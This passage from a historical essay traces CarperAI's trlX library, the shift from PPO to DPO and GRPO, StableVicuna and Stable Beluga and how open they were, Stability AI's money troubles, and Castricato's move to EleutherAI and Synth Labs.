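A developer can minimise this directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model or newly generated answers during training. Castricato pointed out that developers can compute the starting model's probabilities in advance, so only one model has to be in memory. Training then takes about the same resources as ordinary fine-tuning, which people do on gaming cards. He estimated that DPO gets most of the way to PPO's results, and he thought PPO no longer made sense for "random hackers".

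Hugging Face helped make DPO popular. Lambert credited its Zephyr model with starting the trend, because it was the first model trained with DPO that people actually used.

Castricato said that if ILQL had come out a week after ChatGPT, it "would have been the DPO that everyone uses". This is doubtful, because trlX already supported ILQL when ChatGPT appeared, and thousands of people were looking at trlX. ILQL also had stability problems, as he acknowledged. A model trained with it needs extra networks and special code to generate text, whereas DPO produces an ordinary language model that standard software can run.

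Reinforcement learning later came back into use. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, has a model write several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. It doesn't need a network to predict future reward, and in mathematics or programming a simple check of the answer can replace the reward model.

According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), these changes would have made a library built around PPO's reward model "obsolete twice over", so TRL's developers avoid shared structures and prefer to duplicate code. CarperAI had organised trlX around a base trainer that its other trainers inherited from. This was reasonable for two algorithms, but it would have made trlX harder to adapt to later changes.

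### Where the libraries stand

Hugging Face's TRL reached version 1.0 on 31 March 2026, with more than 75 training methods, 3 million downloads a month and 17,800 GitHub stars. Some of those downloads come from automated systems, but other popular tools, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, are also built on TRL. By August the Python Package Index listed version 1.12.0, with von Werra still the first author and Lambert among the others. PPO, the method TRL was originally built for, is now in the experimental part of the library, while GRPO is in the stable part.

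The last change to trlX was on 8 January 2024, a month after CarperAI's researchers presented their paper on it in Singapore. CarperAI never formally closed the project, according to Ecosyste.ms, and people still find it. SourcePulse's *trlx by CarperAI* counted 4,741 stars in May 2026, including seven from the previous month. In one recent year, users reported seven problems and got no reply. Over a similar period, Hugging Face's developers accepted 492 contributions to TRL, according to Ecosyste.ms.

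TRL never fully took over trlX's work on the largest models. Hugging Face acknowledges that TRL still has no tensor parallelism of its own. In comparing TRL with eight other libraries, which do not include trlX, Hugging Face rates systems such as veRL highest for scale. veRL's developers have tested it on a 671-billion-parameter model.

Hugging Face also still hosts CarperAI's work. In June 2026 CarperAI's page there had 14 models, seven datasets and 49 members. The demonstrations, including one for the chatbot StableVicuna, had all stopped working, but a summarising model that CarperAI made as an example for trlX still had about 1,400 downloads a month.

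## What did working inside Stability AI do to CarperAI's open work?

CarperAI apparently never released the large model it announced in October 2022. While at Stability AI, it published a smaller chatbot built on a Meta model, under a licence that barred commercial use, and helped with two larger models that had similar restrictions. But its software stayed open, and Stability probably paid for most of the work on it.

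### The missing 70-billion-parameter model

CarperAI's Hugging Face page lists 14 models. The ten most recently updated are three that edit code, three from a summarising example, two versions of Pythia, one image generator and one chatbot, StableVicuna. The other four were last updated in 2022. If one of them were the model CarperAI announced on 19 October that year, it would have had ten weeks to train it from scratch, collect human feedback and run RLHF. No release can be found elsewhere, nor any notice that the plan was cancelled.

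By early 2023 CarperAI seems to have been busy with code models instead. Nathan Lambert surveyed the groups working on open models in Interconnects' *The RLHF battle lines are drawn*, and described CarperAI as "deep into a project for code models". The models had between 350 million and 6 billion parameters, and CarperAI published a dataset of 10.7 million code changes from GitHub alongside them.

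Meta had also weakened the case for the original plan. In February 2023 it released LLaMA, a family of base models, to researchers who applied for access. The largest had 65 billion parameters, and Meta had trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, about as many as CarperAI's model would have needed. LLaMA's licence barred commercial use, so it could not replace a fully open model, but a laboratory that mainly wanted to work on RLHF could now skip training a base model, the most expensive step. In April Stability AI launched its own base models, Stable LM, and promised a crowd-sourced RLHF programme for them, which would have made a second large model from the same company harder to justify.

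These reasons are guesses. A hardware shortage can't be the whole explanation, because Stability's cluster was large enough for the job. Somebody would have had to put CarperAI's model ahead of the company's other work. Lambert suspected in early 2023 that rising computing costs would stop some open projects, and he asked what business reason a company had for "releasing everything".

### StableVicuna

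In April 2023 Stability AI announced StableVicuna as the world's first open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. In January CarperAI had already published an RLHF-trained model that could only write summaries. StableVicuna had 13 billion parameters and started from Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that academic researchers had fine-tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

Its developers followed the usual three stages. For supervised fine-tuning they combined three datasets:

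- OpenAssistant Conversations, with 161,443 messages that volunteers wrote in 35 languages.
- GPT4All, with 437,605 prompts and responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.
- Alpaca, with 52,000 instructions and answers from another OpenAI model.

They then used trlX to train a reward model, starting from the fine-tuned chatbot. They trained it on 7,213 comparisons from OpenAssistant, 160,800 from Anthropic and 348,718 from a Stanford dataset that draws on Reddit votes. The total of more than half a million was about ten times the number typically needed to train a reward model in 2022. Finally, they ran PPO in trlX.

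CarperAI's coalition had planned to collect new human feedback through Scale AI and Humanloop. By the time of StableVicuna, enough free data existed to do without it, and Stability credited neither company in its announcement. This saved a lot of money, but two thirds of the comparisons came from Reddit users voting on one another's posts rather than on a chatbot's answers.

The first stage also relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so the model, an open alternative to InstructGPT, learned largely by imitating them. If the developers used all three datasets in full, OpenAI's models wrote at least three quarters of the examples, even counting every OpenAssistant message as a separate example. Castricato told Interconnects that in a related experiment at Stability, Stable LM's scores improved when the team put a sentence before each test question saying that OpenAI had trained it.

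Somebody who read only Stability's announcement of StableVicuna would have taken the model for Stability's work. The announcement mentions CarperAI only once, where Stability thanks "Jonathan from CarperAI" for his work on the online demonstration. Stability also thanked Duy Phung, who trained the model, a volunteer called Philwee, who helped to evaluate it, and two Hugging Face employees, who helped to set up the demonstration. But Phung belonged to both Stability and CarperAI, and the model is on CarperAI's Hugging Face page, where it has more likes than any of the other recent models.

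### Was StableVicuna open source?

Nobody could run StableVicuna from the published file alone. It held only the differences between StableVicuna's weights and LLaMA's:

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{StableVicuna}} - \theta_{\text{LLaMA}}.$$

A user had to apply to Meta for LLaMA's weights and then run a script that added the published differences, $\Delta$, to them. Publishing differences was a common way to share a modified LLaMA without passing on Meta's weights, and Vicuna's developers had done the same.

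In *Opening up ChatGPT*, a survey of instruction-following models, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) argued that openness comes in degrees, so a project can be open in one respect and closed in another. The European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* applies this approach to the model. Its main objections are:

- Meta never disclosed what text it had trained LLaMA on.
- CarperAI published code for applying the weight differences, but not the code it had used to train the model.
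- StableVicuna's licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, bars commercial use, and LLaMA had its own non-commercial licence.
- CarperAI published no scientific paper about the model.

StableVicuna was not open source in the usual sense, which is that anyone may use the work for any purpose, including to make money. CarperAI had said in 2022 that an open-source release was crucial for startups as well as academics, but startups could not build a product on StableVicuna.

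Still, the three fine-tuning datasets and the three preference datasets were public, and trlX was available under the permissive MIT licence. According to Ecosyste.ms, trlX version 0.6.0 had already added support for running PPO on LLaMA, with examples, and an example of fine-tuning on the Alpaca data. An experienced engineer could have used these parts to build something close to StableVicuna, though without the exact settings. The Index also points out that leaked copies of LLaMA were circulating widely, so many people could run the model without Meta's permission.

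Most of these limits came from LLaMA, not Stability. CarperAI could have avoided them only by starting from an open base model, such as Pythia, or by training the model it had announced.

### Stable Beluga

A 70-billion-parameter model did appear in July 2023. Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023) presented two models from the company "and its CarperAI lab". Stability AI had first called the models FreeWilly. Stable Beluga 1 was a version of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, and Stable Beluga 2, the 70-billion-parameter model, was a version of Meta's newer Llama 2. On 27 July, Stable Beluga 2 ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models.

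The developers fine-tuned both models on 600,000 examples written by other language models and used no RLHF. They followed a method from Microsoft's Orca paper but used about a tenth as much data.

| | Planned model (October 2022) | StableVicuna (April 2023) | Stable Beluga 2 (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion, according to Habib | 13 billion | 70 billion |
| Starting point | None; trained from scratch | LLaMA, through Vicuna | Llama 2 |
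| RLHF | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human feedback | New, from Scale AI and Humanloop | Existing public datasets | None |
| Weights | Open | Differences from LLaMA | Complete |
| Commercial use | Expected | Barred | Barred |

The last restriction was Stability's choice. Llama 2's licence let all but the very largest companies use it commercially, but Stability released Stable Beluga 2 on narrower terms than Meta required. Stability described the models as research experiments in its announcement. The text from other language models may also have come with conditions.

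Sources again credited the models differently. VentureBeat reported that "Stability's subsidiary CarperAI" had released them, while Stability AI's model page, *Stable Beluga 2*, lists Stability AI as the developer.

### Company work and open work

ChatGPT had brought CarperAI many hobbyists with small models, but CarperAI had designed trlX for companies with large clusters. Stability does not seem to have caused this mismatch. Castricato said trlX had been meant for companies "from the very, very beginning", and by his account CarperAI joined Stability only after starting work on it.

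CarperAI also catered to people with little hardware. Version 0.4 of trlX added low-rank adapters, which in CarperAI's own tests cut memory use by about 30% and training time by about 20% without hurting performance. It also added a more compact optimiser that cut memory use by 15% in one test. Version 0.7.0 improved adapter support for "low-resource settings" and included example scripts for Stability's cluster. Staff time was scarce, however, as Castricato recalled being too busy to help.

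Private work may have taken up some of that time. Lambert told Castricato that CarperAI had probably employed five or more people full-time to do RLHF "in the open and for private industry", and said he would not ask about the private work because confidentiality agreements covered it. Castricato neither confirmed nor disputed this. If Lambert was right, CarperAI learned some things about RLHF that it could not publish. Nobody has said who the clients were or how much of CarperAI's time their work took.

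In return, CarperAI could run experiments that volunteers could hardly have paid for. Castricato said it used about 100 GPUs for its largest PPO runs, which would have cost about $4,000 a day at the rate implied by Mostaque's figures. He advised starting as many PPO runs as possible, perhaps 300, and stopping nearly all of them, since a bad run can usually be spotted within three or four training steps. He said CarperAI mostly tested with Nvidia models of around 100 billion parameters.

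CarperAI released no model of that size, so outsiders benefited from the software and the paper. CarperAI also published CHEESE, a tool for collecting human judgements, and autocrit, a library for training reward models. Castricato believes hardly anyone in open source would have used ILQL if trlX had not included it.

Stability's business may have influenced what CarperAI worked on next. CarperAI's *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning X* (DRLX) is a library for training image generators with reinforcement learning. CarperAI says in the instructions that it has tested the library only with versions of Stability's Stable Diffusion. Still, DRLX is open software that anyone can install, and human feedback for image models was a promising subject in its own right. Lambert had predicted in early 2023 that there would soon be more such work, "especially from Stability".

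### Stability runs short of money

Stability was in financial trouble for much of this time. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) reported in *Inside the $1 billion love affair* that it had fallen behind on its Amazon bills before the $101 million funding round of October 2022 and caught up only when the new investors came in. By the end of January 2023, a partner at Coatue, the fund that had co-led the round, was telling the company to find a new chief executive. Later that year, Stability began to run low on cash again as its computing costs rose.

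According to Data Center Dynamics' summary of a Forbes investigation, Stability expected in October 2023 to spend $99 million on computing that year. It had underpaid Amazon by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million due for August on time. It also owed Google Cloud $1 million and CoreWeave $600,000. It planned to resell its computing capacity to raise money.

*Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) reported that the company was spending roughly $8 million a month on bills and payroll, against revenue of $1.2 million in August. That is slightly too low to fit the figure of $99 million a year for computing alone, which works out to $8.25 million a month. If the $8 million counted only what Stability actually paid, the unpaid invoices would explain some of the gap.

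Coatue demanded Mostaque's resignation in October 2023, and Stability looked for a buyer. Mostaque resigned in March 2024, and two other executives became interim chief executives. Mathews and Garfinkle also reported, citing a person with direct knowledge, that Mostaque had discussed a sale with a founder of Hugging Face. The talks apparently did not lead to a sale. If they had, Hugging Face, which already had TRL, would also have owned the company behind trlX.

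None of these articles mentions CarperAI. Castricato had left or was about to leave when the unpaid bills that Forbes found for August came due, although money was already getting tight while he was there. A company that can't pay for its GPUs has good reason to cut research it gives away, so the lack of money may well have affected CarperAI, but no one involved has said so.

### Castricato leaves

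Castricato gave a personal reason for returning to EleutherAI in the summer of 2023. "I long for the days of being an engineer," he told Interconnects, and he described a happy day as getting up, writing code, eating a little and going to sleep. His job at Stability was probably very different by then. According to M12, Microsoft's venture fund, he had become the company's head of language models and was responsible for releasing Stable Beluga 2. He may also have had reasons he didn't give, since he had little to gain from criticising a former employer in public.

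That September he took part in the first hackathon of the New England RLHF Hackers, at Brown University. EleutherAI published the results, and most of the group's members worked with EleutherAI as volunteers or employees. Castricato worked on getting a chatbot to avoid a subject. Telling a model not to mention something often makes the model mention it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant immediately think of one.

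His team had a language model write conversations in which an assistant recommended the operating system Ubuntu. A second model criticised the last reply and rewrote it without Ubuntu. The team gave the original reply a reward of 0 and the revision a reward of 1, and planned to train on these pairs with ILQL. Much of this came from his previous job. Autocrit ran the criticism and rewriting with smaller Stable Beluga models, of which only the 13-billion-parameter one did it reliably. According to EleutherAI, the team had 200,000 conversations on many subjects by the group's second hackathon in October.

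Castricato had meanwhile founded a company, Synth Labs, with Nathan Lile, formerly Mostaque's chief of staff at Stability, and Francis deSouza, a former chief executive of the biotechnology company Illumina. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had started as a project within EleutherAI, with EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, as an adviser. M12 co-led the company's first funding round in March 2024, according to McNulty (2024) in *Founders Feature*.

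Synth Labs sells tools for evaluating and adjusting language models, especially open ones. Castricato told Interconnects that companies and researchers mean very different things by alignment. A company wants a model that serves its business goals, obeys the law and doesn't embarrass it. He still wanted a wider range of views from EleutherAI's volunteers. Synth Labs lent EleutherAI some of its GPUs for the paper from the pink elephant project.

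### When did CarperAI stop?

CarperAI seems never to have announced that it was ending, and its work continued after Castricato left. It updated an image model on 20 September 2023 and a week later posted news of its DRLX experiments, the last new research on its public pages. The trlX paper was published in December, but it described earlier work. Castricato was the only author of a workshop abstract that month, and he listed only EleutherAI as his affiliation. CarperAI last changed trlX in January 2024.

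When Castricato spoke to Lambert on 27 February 2024, he mentioned hardware that CarperAI had used "towards the end", so he regarded CarperAI as finished by then. It most likely ended between October 2023 and January 2024. The only later activity on its Hugging Face page is a December 2024 update to the largest code model. This was probably minor maintenance, since the two smaller models in that series have not changed since January 2023.
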